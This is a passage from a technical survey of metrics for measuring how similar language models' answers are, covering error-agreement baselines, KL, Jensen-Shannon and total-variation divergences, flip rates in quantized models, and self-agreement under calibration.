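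The result also depends on which other models the researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated. The correlations appeared as they added models from other companies. If the sample contains only related models, a mistake they share looks like the result of a hard question. The low correlations on the full leaderboards could therefore mean that the models have little in common beyond the effect of question difficulty, or that all of them are too alike for the method to detect their similarity. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

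### A baseline estimated from other models

Tieman and Markou chose a null model between these two. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), uses the 25 pairings of the two models' five sampled answers to each question, added up over the test:

CWA = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

For the baseline, let w1 and w2 be the two models' rates of wrong answers:

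expected CWA = [w1·w2 / (w1 + w2 − w1·w2)] · h

If the two models fail independently, the fraction in brackets is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The collision rate h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimate it for each question from the other 36 models in their sample, then average over questions. If the other models' wrong answers to a question are 12 B's, 6 C's and 2 D's, the collision rate for that question is (12·11 + 6·5 + 2·1) / (20·19) = 0.43. An even spread would give 0.33.

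The usual correction then converts CWA into a score. When models A and B give the same wrong answer on 7 of their 12 joint failures, their CWA is 0.18, as calculated earlier. The corrected score depends on the collision rate, and so does discrete CAPA if the researcher replaces the even spread with the same rate:

| Collision rate | Corrected CWA | Discrete CAPA with this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (even spread) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
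| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In the last row, when A and B both fail, they give the same wrong answer only 58% of the time, less often than the other models do. The scores remain positive because A and B both fail on 12 questions, while independent models with their accuracies would both fail on only 6. The baseline assumes that each model is equally likely to fail on every question, so it removes the effect of popular distractors but not the effect of questions that are hard for both models. Tieman and Markou acknowledge this.

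Across the benchmarks, two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly over the incorrect options. With four options the ratio cannot exceed 3, so the 3.2 must come from a benchmark that includes questions with more options. CAPA assumes this even spread, and its corrected score was higher than CWA's for the same pair of models, although the two measures ranked pairs almost identically.

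On easy questions, many of the pairs of wrong answers used to estimate h can come from the same model. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so this probably makes the baseline too high. If only two of the other models fail on a question, and each gives five wrong answers, 20 of the 45 possible pairs contain two answers from the same model. When all the other models fail, such pairs make up only about 2% of the total.

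### How strongly distractors attract wrong answers

The case for a measured collision rate depends on how unevenly models spread their wrong answers. Figures from Kim and colleagues suggest a large effect. Pairs of models gave matching wrong answers about 1.8 times as often as an even spread predicts on Helm, and about 3.3 times as often on Hugging Face. The rate was higher than predicted for 97.5% of pairs on Helm and all pairs on Hugging Face.

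Several benchmarks from 2026 report a different statistic, the share of wrong answers that fall on a question's most popular distractor. This share is easy to misread because one distractor will usually lead by luck. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance exam questions, calculates the correct chance baseline for questions that all 17 of its models got wrong. If the 17 answers fall at random on three distractors, the most popular one gets 45% on average, rather than the 33% expected from an even split. With two distractors, it gets 60% rather than 50%.

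The comparison matters for Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, who tested 14 models on matching proverbs to situations in three languages. They compare the share on the most popular distractor with 0.33 and conclude that models converge on the same mistakes in all three. With so few wrong answers per question, random choice would give a much higher share:

| Language | Average number of models wrong | Share expected from random choice | Observed share |
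|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.4 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Amharic | 9.8 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The expected shares here are calculated for the nearest whole number of wrong models. They would probably be somewhat higher if the calculation let that number vary between questions. Only the Arabic result is then good evidence of convergence. The Amharic result fits the rest of the paper, in which most models scored close to chance on Amharic and chose the three kinds of distractor about equally often. The collision rate avoids the problem because under random choice it averages 1/(K − 1), regardless of how many models are wrong.

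Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* On four-option questions, the models that answered wrongly chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. If this is the share that chose the most popular distractor, questions that only one or two models missed raise the average. The majority vote is stronger evidence that the models share errors. It scored 84.3% across the 15 models, below the best single model's 90.5%, while a vote of 15 independent models with the same accuracies would have scored about 98%.

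The way a test's distractors are written also matters. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of social reasoning, some questions had one distractor written by a human expert and two written by a Qwen model. The expert's distractor attracted 22% of the wrong answers from 17 models, and each generated one attracted about 39%. The pattern was nearly the same for Qwen models and other models. This uneven split alone would raise the collision rate only from 0.33 to 0.35, so high rates must come mostly from the content of particular questions.

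Not every test shows the effect. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, marked one distractor per question as the tempting one and found no evidence that models preferred it. The models' wrong answers were spread roughly evenly over the three wrong options. Assuming an even spread may therefore give a reasonable baseline for one benchmark and one that is far too low for another. A researcher with answers from many models can check whether the assumption holds.

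### Errors that all models share

A baseline from other models has a clear advantage for finding out what is special about a pair. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The average for all pairs was 60%, so this strongly suggests a connection between the two models, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated one. An even-spread baseline would also make an ordinary pair, at 60%, look closely related.

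When one model judges another to catch its errors, the same subtraction can hide the risk from errors that all models share. These errors are the worst case for oversight, because replacing the judge with another model will not expose them.

The design of a population baseline determines how much of this it hides. Suppose all 38 models in a sample were exact copies that got 30% of the questions wrong. The collision rate would be 1 and the expected CWA would be 0.09 / 0.51 = 0.18, but the corrected CWA would still be 1, because the baseline is calculated as if the models failed independently of each other. The item response model of Jo and colleagues could attribute every answer to the difficulty of the options, which would leave no correlation between the models. A score based only on which wrong answers the models choose when both fail would be undefined, because it would be zero divided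 by zero.

It also makes sense to remove some universal errors, because many of them come from the test. All 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues missed the same five of the 305 multiple-choice questions. One asked about a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. On the other two, the correct answer was of the "both" or "none" type, which models tend to avoid. *FinExam-10K* checked 30 of the questions that were hardest for its models and found that 17 lacked a table or case description needed to answer them. A population baseline discounts the shared wrong answers on such questions, but it discounts real misconceptions in the same way. Removing the faulty questions and keeping the even-spread baseline avoids discounting those misconceptions.

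The choice matters most for studies of change over time. If new models increasingly choose the same wrong answers, the collision rate also rises, and a pair's corrected CWA could stay flat while its number of shared errors grows. CAPA would rise, because its chance term uses only the two models' own results. A researcher using a population baseline can avoid this problem by estimating the collision rate from a fixed set of older models.

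## Divergences between answer distributions

CAPA and expected agreement measure how often answers drawn from two models would match. A divergence compares the two distributions directly, so an exact copy of a model always has a divergence of 0 from the original. Divergences need no answer key, but they lack CAPA's correction for accuracy.

### The definitions, worked through on one question

Suppose model 1 assigns probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to a question's three options, and model 2 assigns Q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Their top-1 answers match, and their expected agreement is 0.35 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.41.

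The best-known divergence, Kullback-Leibler (KL), averages the logarithm of p/q over model 1's answers:

KL(P, Q) = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

For the example, this is 0.7 × 0.485 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.340 bits. The unit comes from coding theory. Compressing a long record of model 1's answers with a code designed for model 2's takes 0.34 more bits per answer than with a code designed for model 1's. Papers that use natural logarithms report KL in nats, and one nat equals 1.443 bits.

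Swapping the models gives KL(Q, P) = −0.5 × 0.485 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.457 bits. This direction gives a higher value because model 2 often gives the third answer, which model 1 rarely gives. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which compares generated text with real text, uses the two directions to detect different faults. KL from the real text to the generator is high if the generator misses things that real texts contain, and the reverse is high if it writes things that real texts don't contain.

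Jeffreys divergence adds the two directions, which gives 0.797 bits here. Some papers, including *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, use the average instead, which is 0.399 bits, so published values for the same pair of models can differ by a factor of two.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of both, M = (0.6, 0.15, 0.25):

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The two KL values are 0.106 and 0.081, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.094 bits. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.306. Papers often abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as JSD.

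Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q| = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.30

Hellinger distance uses square roots of the probabilities:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q)) = √(1 − 0.933) = 0.259

| Measure | Value in the example | Symmetric | Highest possible value | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.340 or 0.457 bits | no | none | no |
| Jeffreys (sum) | 0.797 bits | yes | none | no |
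| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.094 bits | yes | 1 bit | no |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.306 | yes | 1 | yes |
| Total variation | 0.300 | yes | 1 | yes |
| Hellinger distance | 0.259 | yes | 1 | yes |

A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. Jensen-Shannon divergence does not satisfy it. The divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from (0.5, 0.5), so the detour totals 0.623 bits. The square root of the divergence is a metric, and in this example it gives 1.116 for the detour and 1 for the direct route. *AdaSD* (2025), a method for speeding up text generation, uses the square root and cites a 2003 paper by Endres and Schindelin for this result. The triangle inequality matters when clustering models or drawing a map of them.

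### Probabilities near zero

KL(P, Q) is infinite if model 2 gives probability 0 to an option that model 1 sometimes chooses. If only model 1 gives an option probability 0, that option's term counts as 0. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) justifies this convention by the limit of x · log x as x approaches 0. Jeffreys divergence is infinite in both cases. The other four measures stay finite.

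Language models rarely give an option a probability of exactly 0, but tiny probabilities cause almost as much trouble for KL divergence. Suppose model 1 gives an option 0.05, and the interface to model 2 leaves that option off its list of most probable tokens. If the researcher fills in 0.002 for model 2, the option contributes 0.23 bits to KL(P, Q), compared with 0.73 bits if the researcher uses 0.000002. The same choice changes the option's contribution to Jensen-Shannon divergence by 0.005 bits and to total variation by 0.001.

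Five sampled answers per model give an unbiased estimate of expected agreement, but biased estimates of divergences. The KL estimate is infinite whenever model 1 gives an answer that doesn't appear among model 2's five. The total variation estimate stays finite but is too high on average, because two small samples rarely have the same counts even when the models are identical. For two identical models that each give (0.5, 0.5), the estimate from five answers each averages about 0.25, although the true value is 0. For closed models that return only text, divergences therefore need many more samples than expected agreement does.

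### Total variation as overlap

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. Adding this up over the options gives:

Σ min(p, q) = 1 − TV

In the example, the smaller probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, which is 1 − 0.3. This overlap is also the observed agreement in a fuzzy kappa that uses the minimum.

The overlap, Σ min(p, q), is the highest rate at which the two models could give the same answer under any coupling, meaning any way of drawing their answers jointly that leaves each model's own distribution unchanged. The models cannot both choose an option more often than the model that gives it the lower probability chooses it, and summing this limit over all options gives the overlap.

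One coupling reaches this limit. With probability 0.7, it draws a single answer for both models, in the proportions 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.1. Otherwise, it draws model 1's answer in proportion to what remains of its distribution, (0.2, 0.1, 0), and model 2's in proportion to (0, 0, 0.3). These remainders have no option in common, so the models agree exactly 70% of the time, compared with 41% when their answers are drawn independently.

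Speculative decoding uses such a coupling. A small, fast model drafts tokens, and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Under the standard acceptance rule, the larger model's output keeps its own distribution, and the chance of accepting a drafted token equals the overlap. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses the average overlap to judge quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. Its method needed 5–6 bits per weight on average to reach an overlap of 0.99 with the original model, but as few as 3.3 bits to keep benchmark accuracy within its normal random variation.

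Helcig and colleagues prefer overlap to KL because overlap can be read as a percentage. Pinsker's inequality does use KL to give an upper bound on total variation, TV ≤ √(KL / 2) with KL in nats, but the bound is often loose. In the example, the bound is 0.34, fairly close to the true value of 0.30. If model 2 instead gave (0.7, 0.299999, 0.000001), total variation would be 0.10 and the bound would be 0.73.

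### Answer options, tokens and vocabularies

A divergence can compare probabilities over four answer options or over every token in a model's vocabulary. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that grouping tokens into answers never raises total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If one model writes "yes" and the other writes "Yes", their token distributions differ, but this difference disappears when both tokens are grouped into the same answer.

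The theorem does not cover the rescaling that researchers usually apply to option probabilities. Suppose model 1 assigns probability 0.001 to option A and 0 to option B, model 2 assigns 0 to A and 0.001 to B, and both spread the remaining 0.999 identically over other tokens. Their total variation is 0.001. After the probabilities of A and B are rescaled to sum to 1, model 1 assigns probability 1 to A, model 2 assigns probability 1 to B, and their total variation is 1.

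A large divergence over the whole vocabulary may also have little to do with the answers. Qamar and colleagues compressed the model Teuken-7B to four bits and tested it on questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, and 4.84% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the total variation between the original and compressed models was 0.56. They measured total variation at the first token after the prompt and accuracy from the probabilities of complete answers, so some of the 0.56 could come from different ways of starting a reply.

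Comparing whole vocabularies is also difficult when the models split text into different tokens. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *A Perplexity and Menger Curvature-Based Approach for Similarity Evaluation*, computed Jensen-Shannon divergence only for pairs whose vocabularies overlap by at least 70%:

overlap = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in vocabulary 1 + tokens in vocabulary 2)

Vocabularies of 50,000 and 30,000 tokens would need to share 28,000. Among eight models that met this condition with one another, the lowest divergence was 0.071, between Pythia-6.9b and its fine-tuned version, Dolly-v2-7b. The highest was 0.323, between Dolly-v2-7b and GPT-2. For other pairs, Zhang and Yang compare how each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, changes from word to word. This requires only the probabilities of the words that appear in the text.

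Multiple-choice tests largely avoid the problem of differing tokens because the options are the same for every model. Researchers still have to convert token probabilities into option probabilities, but they can then compute the divergence between two models even if the models use different tokens.

### Mapping a thousand models

No one can add up KL over every text that a model might write. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) approximates it for 1,018 models using 10,000 fixed pieces of text, averaging 972 bytes:

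1. For each model, record the logarithm of the probability it gives to each text.
2. Subtract the model's own average from its 10,000 values.
3. Subtract, for each text, the average over all models.
4. For any two models, square the differences between their values and add them up. Dividing the sum by twice the number of texts gives the approximate KL in nats.

This works because, for two similar models, KL is about half the variance of log(p / q). If two models give (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), the exact KL is 0.0064 nats and half the variance is 0.0063. The approximation gets worse as the models become less similar. For P and Q in the earlier example, half the variance over model 1's answers is 0.156 nats, while the exact KL is 0.236 in one direction and 0.317 in the other.

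The method runs each model once instead of once per pair, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of models. But because of step 2, the distance between two models is 0 if one's log-probability is lower than the other's by the same amount on every text, even though that model predicts text worse.

Models with different vocabularies can share the map because each model gives a text one total log-probability, however it splits the text into tokens. To allow comparison with other studies, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* divides KL by text length in bytes. The nearest neighbour of deepseek-llm-7b-base was another DeepSeek base model, at 0.194 bits per byte, and its chat version was second, at 0.364. For two Llama-2 models, the approximation had a correlation of 0.893 with token-by-token KL. The correlation was 0.904 in a test on 287 models, but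 that test compared the approximation with another approximation because the exact values were too hard to compute.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used the same vectors to show what counts as a large value:

| Comparison | Typical KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same model trained with different random seeds | about 0.1 |
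| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

The quantization figure of 0.44 bits per byte is suspiciously high. At about four bytes per token, it equals 1.2 nats per token, whereas Felicio's token-by-token measurements, described below, give a median of only 0.0009 nats for 8-bit rounding. The two studies used different models and quantization methods, but a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that the vectors also reflect something else. Kishino and colleagues found that quantization shifted the vectors of all eight Llama-2 models in almost the same direction, which points to a systematic effect. The scale is therefore safer for ranking models measured with these vectors than for interpreting KL values from another method.

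*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to responses by using the probability of a response given its prompt and averaging the KL divergence over prompts. This is closer to how people use these models.

Other work turns a divergence into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, do this with Jeffreys divergence:

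predictive similarity = exp(−τ · ½ [KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P)])

They use it to compare two questions under one model, so they can group a benchmark's questions. The formula would also work for two models on one question, but the score would depend on which other pairs are in the study, because τ is 1 divided by the median divergence. A pair at the median always scores 0.37. The two models in the example, whose divergence is 0.399 bits, would score 0.37 if that were the median and 0.61 if the median were twice as high.

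### How many answers a divergence changes

Researchers who compress models want to know whether the smaller version still gives the same answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy doesn't reveal this. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy changed by at most about 2% because the two kinds of flip largely cancelled out. Wrong answers changed more easily because their top two options were usually closer in probability. In Llama2-70b, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

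KL divergence ranked the compressed models on the MMLU benchmark almost exactly as flips did, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Like error consistency, this definition of a flip leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the MMLU flip counts by 43%.

A high rank correlation does not determine how many flips a given KL implies. Felicio (October 2026) measured the relationship between KL and flips in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The perturbations included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text, compared their next-token distributions at every position, and counted a flip wherever the most probable token changed.

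The flip rate, the share of positions where the top token changes, was close to the average total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that the top token changes at about 4% of positions. KL was much harder to convert to a flip rate. The flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text.

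The square root appears because doubling a small disturbance moves the gap between the top two tokens about twice as far but increases KL about fourfold. An improvement in KL therefore overstates the improvement in answers. Felicio found that training a model with quantization in mind reduced KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary quantization, but reduced flips only to 55–77%. The square roots of the KL ratios are 54–75%, close to the range for flips.

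The factor varies because reports average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose that each token's KL is four times the square of its total variation, which is close to what Felicio measured, and that two copies disturb 100 tokens in different patterns:

| | Every token changes a little | Ten tokens change a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation per affected token | 0.02 | 0.20 |
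| KL per affected token, nats | 0.0016 | 0.16 |
| Average total variation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average KL, nats | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| Square root of average KL | 0.04 | 0.126 |

Both copies should flip about two tokens in 100, but average KL is ten times as high for the second copy. Squaring gives the few large changes extra weight, and taking the root after averaging doesn't undo this. On grade-school math problems, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens, a few tokens contribute most of the divergence, while on Wikipedia text it is spread more evenly. This difference in concentration accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor.

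Taking the root for each token before averaging avoids the problem. The conversion factor for Hellinger distance, averaged this way, varied only 1.5-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for total variation and 3.6-fold for the square root of average Jensen-Shannon divergence. On a multiple-choice test, this is a reason to average the Jensen-Shannon distance over questions rather than take the root of the average divergence.

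Within one model and one text, KL still ranked the copies correctly, with only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it gave the lower value to the copy with more flips in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. (These figures leave out pairs whose flip rates differ by less than 10%.)

### Why the ratio is near one, and when it isn't

A ratio of one can arise in a simple case. Suppose a model's top probability on two-option questions is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and compression moves 0.02 of probability towards or away from the top answer at random. The answer can flip only if its probability was below 0.52, which is true of 4% of questions, and the shift goes against it, which happens half the time. The flip rate is therefore 2%, equal to the total variation.

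Total variation does not guarantee this ratio. Felicio proves only that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. In the section's first example, model 1's gap is 0.5, so a flip requires at least 0.25. The total variation there is 0.30, but model 2 still prefers the first option. Averaging the same result over many tokens gives an upper limit on flips, and the compressed copies typically reached only 16% of that limit.

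The ratio stayed fairly close to 1 in later tests. It was between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models on computer code, a kind of text Felicio had not used before. In a further test on three new models, its median fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code.

These results concern small, fairly random changes to one model and don't apply to unrelated models. If one model always gives (0.9, 0.1) and another always gives (0.6, 0.4), total variation is 0.30 but their top-1 answers never differ. With (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), total variation is only 0.02 but their top-1 answers always differ. Felicio found that total variation predicted disagreement within 3.6% on average for 20 pairs of different models on mathematics problems, but the models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokens. Felicio also warns that even fine-tuned versions of one model need their own test.

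The number of flips also doesn't measure how much they harm accuracy. Two methods of deleting weights gave Gemma-3-4B the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

### Correcting a divergence for accuracy

The main objection to divergences as measures of similarity is that they shrink as both models become more accurate. When models put probability 1 on their top-1 answers, average total variation is 1 minus raw agreement, and the same is true of Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger. For the independent models described earlier, with four options per question, it is 0.667 if both are right half the time and 0.187 if both are right 90% of the time. The second pair looks much more similar, although neither pair shares anything beyond its accuracy. (Two models that spread their probability almost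 evenly over the options also get a low divergence, whatever their accuracy.)

Goel and colleagues gave this as their reason for using CAPA instead of Jensen-Shannon divergence, although they found similar but noisier trends with Jensen-Shannon in their main studies. In 2025, they said it was an open problem to correct the divergence for accuracy while keeping its information-theoretic properties.

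They also considered putting 1 − JSD into CAPA's formula but rejected the idea because the result would be hard to interpret. That objection is weaker for total variation, since 1 − TV is the highest agreement that any coupling can reach. A worse problem for both versions is that the formula divides by zero when m1 equals m2. The two imaginary models behind CAPA's chance agreement then have identical distributions, so their divergence is 0 and chance agreement is 1.

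Shuffling real distributions avoids these imaginary models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used shuffling to correct measures of similarity between networks' internal activations. They repeatedly shuffled one network's inputs relative to the other's, recalculated the similarity each time, and rescaled the score so that values typical of shuffled data became 0. Much of the reported convergence between large networks disappeared after this correction.

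A similar correction for answer distributions might look like this. It is an illustration, not an established method:

1. Reorder the options of every question so that the correct one comes first.
2. Shuffle model 2's distributions among questions with the same number of options, then shuffle the distractors within each distribution.
3. Calculate the average total variation between model 1's distributions and the shuffled ones.
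4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The average result is the chance divergence.
5. Calculate the corrected score as 1 − observed divergence / chance divergence.

In the earlier example of two four-option questions, each model gives probability 0.7 to the correct option on question 1 and 0.7 to a distractor on question 2. All other probabilities are 0.1. The chance divergence is 0.40. If the models favour the same distractor, the observed divergence is 0 and the score is 1. If they favour different ones, the observed divergence is 0.30 and the score is 0.25. The corresponding CAPA values are 0.33 and 0.08.

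The shuffles keep every distribution that each model produced, so each model's accuracy, average probability on the correct option and sharpness stay the same. For the independent models above, observed and chance divergence are equal on average at either level of accuracy, so both pairs score about 0.

The shuffles separate each distribution from its question, so shared difficulty and shared distractors both count as similarity, as they do in CAPA. A researcher who wants to exclude shared difficulty can leave the questions in place and shuffle only the distractors. In the two-question example, the chance divergence is then 0.20, and the scores are 1 and −0.50. Both versions also remove any preference for particular answer letters from the baseline, so a shared preference can still raise the score.

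The correction works poorly with KL because shuffling often pairs a confident right answer with a confident wrong one. If model 1 gives the correct option a probability of 0.999 and model 2 gives it 0.000001, that option alone contributes about 20 bits. A few such pairs can determine the baseline.

Total variation only partly solves the problem that Goel and colleagues described. Each pair of models has its own chance divergence, so the corrected scores no longer form a metric. When all probabilities are 0 or 1 and every question has the same number of options, the corrected score equals discrete CAPA, so it is just as noisy on nearly solved tests.

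## Why a model can score below 1 against its own copy

Expected agreement, on which CAPA is built, hardly separates the two pairs of models that Goel and colleagues used to argue for probabilities, and it ranks the near-identical pair slightly lower. Total variation separates them clearly:

| Pair | Expected agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | 0.4998 | 0.02 |
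| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) | 0.5098 | 0.48 |

The models' uncertainty limits their expected agreement. A model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 cannot have an expected agreement above 0.51 with any model, including a copy of itself.

### Self-agreement

A model's expected agreement with an exact copy is its self-agreement. Using the same distribution twice in the formula gives:

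self-agreement = average over questions of Σ p(option)²

A model's agreement with its own copy is 1 only if the model always puts probability 1 on one option. With two options, agreement is 0.9802 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.5002 when they are 0.51 and 0.49. With K options, the minimum is 1/K, which occurs when all options are equally likely.

The expected agreement of two different models depends on both their self-agreements and the difference between their distributions:

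expected agreement = average of the two self-agreements − ½ · average over questions of Σ (p1 − p2)²

For the near-identical pair, the average self-agreement is 0.5002 and the difference between the distributions subtracts 0.0004, which leaves 0.4998. For the other pair, the average is 0.7402 and the difference subtracts 0.2304, which leaves 0.5098. The second result is higher because the sharpness of the (0.99, 0.01) model raises the average self-agreement by more than the larger difference takes away.

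A model's best match is therefore often a sharper model rather than its own copy. For example, a model that gives two answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) has an expected agreement of 0.52 with its copy and 0.58 with a model that gives them (0.9, 0.1).

### Self-agreement of a calibrated model

If a model is calibrated for every option, its self-agreement equals m, the average probability it gives to the correct option. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to 1,000 options across a test. Calibration means that 200 of these are correct, so they add 200 × 0.2 = 40 to the total probability on correct options. They also add 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 to the total of squared probabilities. The same holds for every other probability, so the two totals are equal.

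The result goes back to a theorem in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) about networks trained separately on the same task. If their combined predictions are calibrated for every class, the average rate at which two of the networks disagree equals their average error rate. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) simplified the proof and showed that the theorem applies to the probabilities of any single model. They call the sum of squared probabilities "predicted accuracy", because it is the accuracy that sampled answers would have if the correct answers followed the model's own distribution. In their example, a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, but the first class is correct 70% of the time. The model's predicted accuracy is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, but its sampled answers would be right only 0.7 × 0.2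 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time.

Calibration of the top-1 answer alone is not enough when there are more than two options. Suppose a model always gives 0.7 to one of four options, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest. Its top-1 answer is right 70% of the time, so its top-1 answers are perfectly calibrated. The rest of the time, the correct option is one it gave 0. Its self-agreement is 0.58, but m is only 0.49.

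Self-agreement needs no answer key, so a researcher might want to use it in place of m when calculating CAPA's chance agreement. Kirsch and Gal's main objection to the original theorem applies here too. Checking a model's calibration on a new test requires that test's correct answers. In their experiments, groups of networks were also less well calibrated where the members disagreed more.

### CAPA's limit for a calibrated copy

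If a model is calibrated for every option, we can put m in place of expected agreement in CAPA's formula. When every question has K options, the model's score against its own copy simplifies to:

CAPA with own copy = (K·m − 1) / (K·m + K − 2)

Goel and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their definition. A model that always gives (0.8, 0.2) on two-option questions, and is right 80% of the time, has an m of 0.68, so its score is 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.26. Other values are:

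| m | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On a two-option test, a calibrated model's CAPA score against its own copy never exceeds 0.5. CAPA equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. A calibrated model with an m of 0.99 disagrees with its copy on 1% of questions. Two independent models with the same m disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98% of questions. The copies disagree about half as often as independent models, so the score is just under 0.5.

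Goel and colleagues knew that CAPA stays below 1 for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and did not consider this a problem. They wanted observed agreement to be higher for two models that both give the same option a probability near 1 than for two that both give probabilities of (0.8, 0.2).

### When the low score is right

Suppose a developer asks the (0.8, 0.2) model each question twice and draws both answers at random. Each answer is wrong 32% of the time. On the 80% of questions where the model favours the correct option, both answers are wrong with probability 0.04. On the rest, both are wrong with probability 0.64. Overall, both are wrong 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16).

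Both answers would be wrong 10.2% of the time if they were independent, and 32% of the time if they always matched. They are actually both wrong 16% of the time, which is 26% of the way from 10.2% to 32%, and that fraction is exactly the model's CAPA with its copy. The second draw exposes some of the first draw's errors, so a score of 1 would overstate how much the two share.

This reasoning assumes that the developer draws answers at random. If the software always returns the most probable answer, the copies always agree and the second answer adds no information. Discrete CAPA then gives the right score, because it is 1 between any imperfect model and its copy.

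### When it misleads

A low score against a copy is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out whether two models are the same. Suppose a company fine-tunes the (0.8, 0.2) model so that it gives the same top-1 answers with a probability of 0.99. Both versions are right on 80% of the questions:

| Pair | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Original and its copy | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Original and fine-tuned version | 0.79 | 0.48 |
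| Fine-tuned version and its copy | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A search for the original's copy by highest CAPA would choose the fine-tuned version instead.

CAPA scores are also hard to compare across model families, because the maximum score depends on how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues found that the leaderboard probabilities they used were calibrated for base models but overconfident for instruction-tuned ones. A CAPA of 0.4 could therefore be close to the maximum for two base models but well below it for two instruction-tuned models. The maximum also depends on ability. On a four-option test, exact copies of a calibrated model score 0.32 if the model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.60, and 0.46 if that average is 0.90.

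Two models' scores against their own copies also limit their score against each other. If all questions have the same number of options, CAPA between the models cannot exceed the geometric mean of their copy scores. This limit also follows from CAPA's definition and is not a published result. In the earlier two-question example, the copy scores are 0.495 for model 1 and 0.091 for model 2, so the limit is √(0.495 × 0.091) = 0.21. The two models' actual CAPA is also 0.21, which looks low but is the highest score possible given their copy scores. Any two models that are calibrated for every option must score below 0.5.

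### Nei's genetic identity

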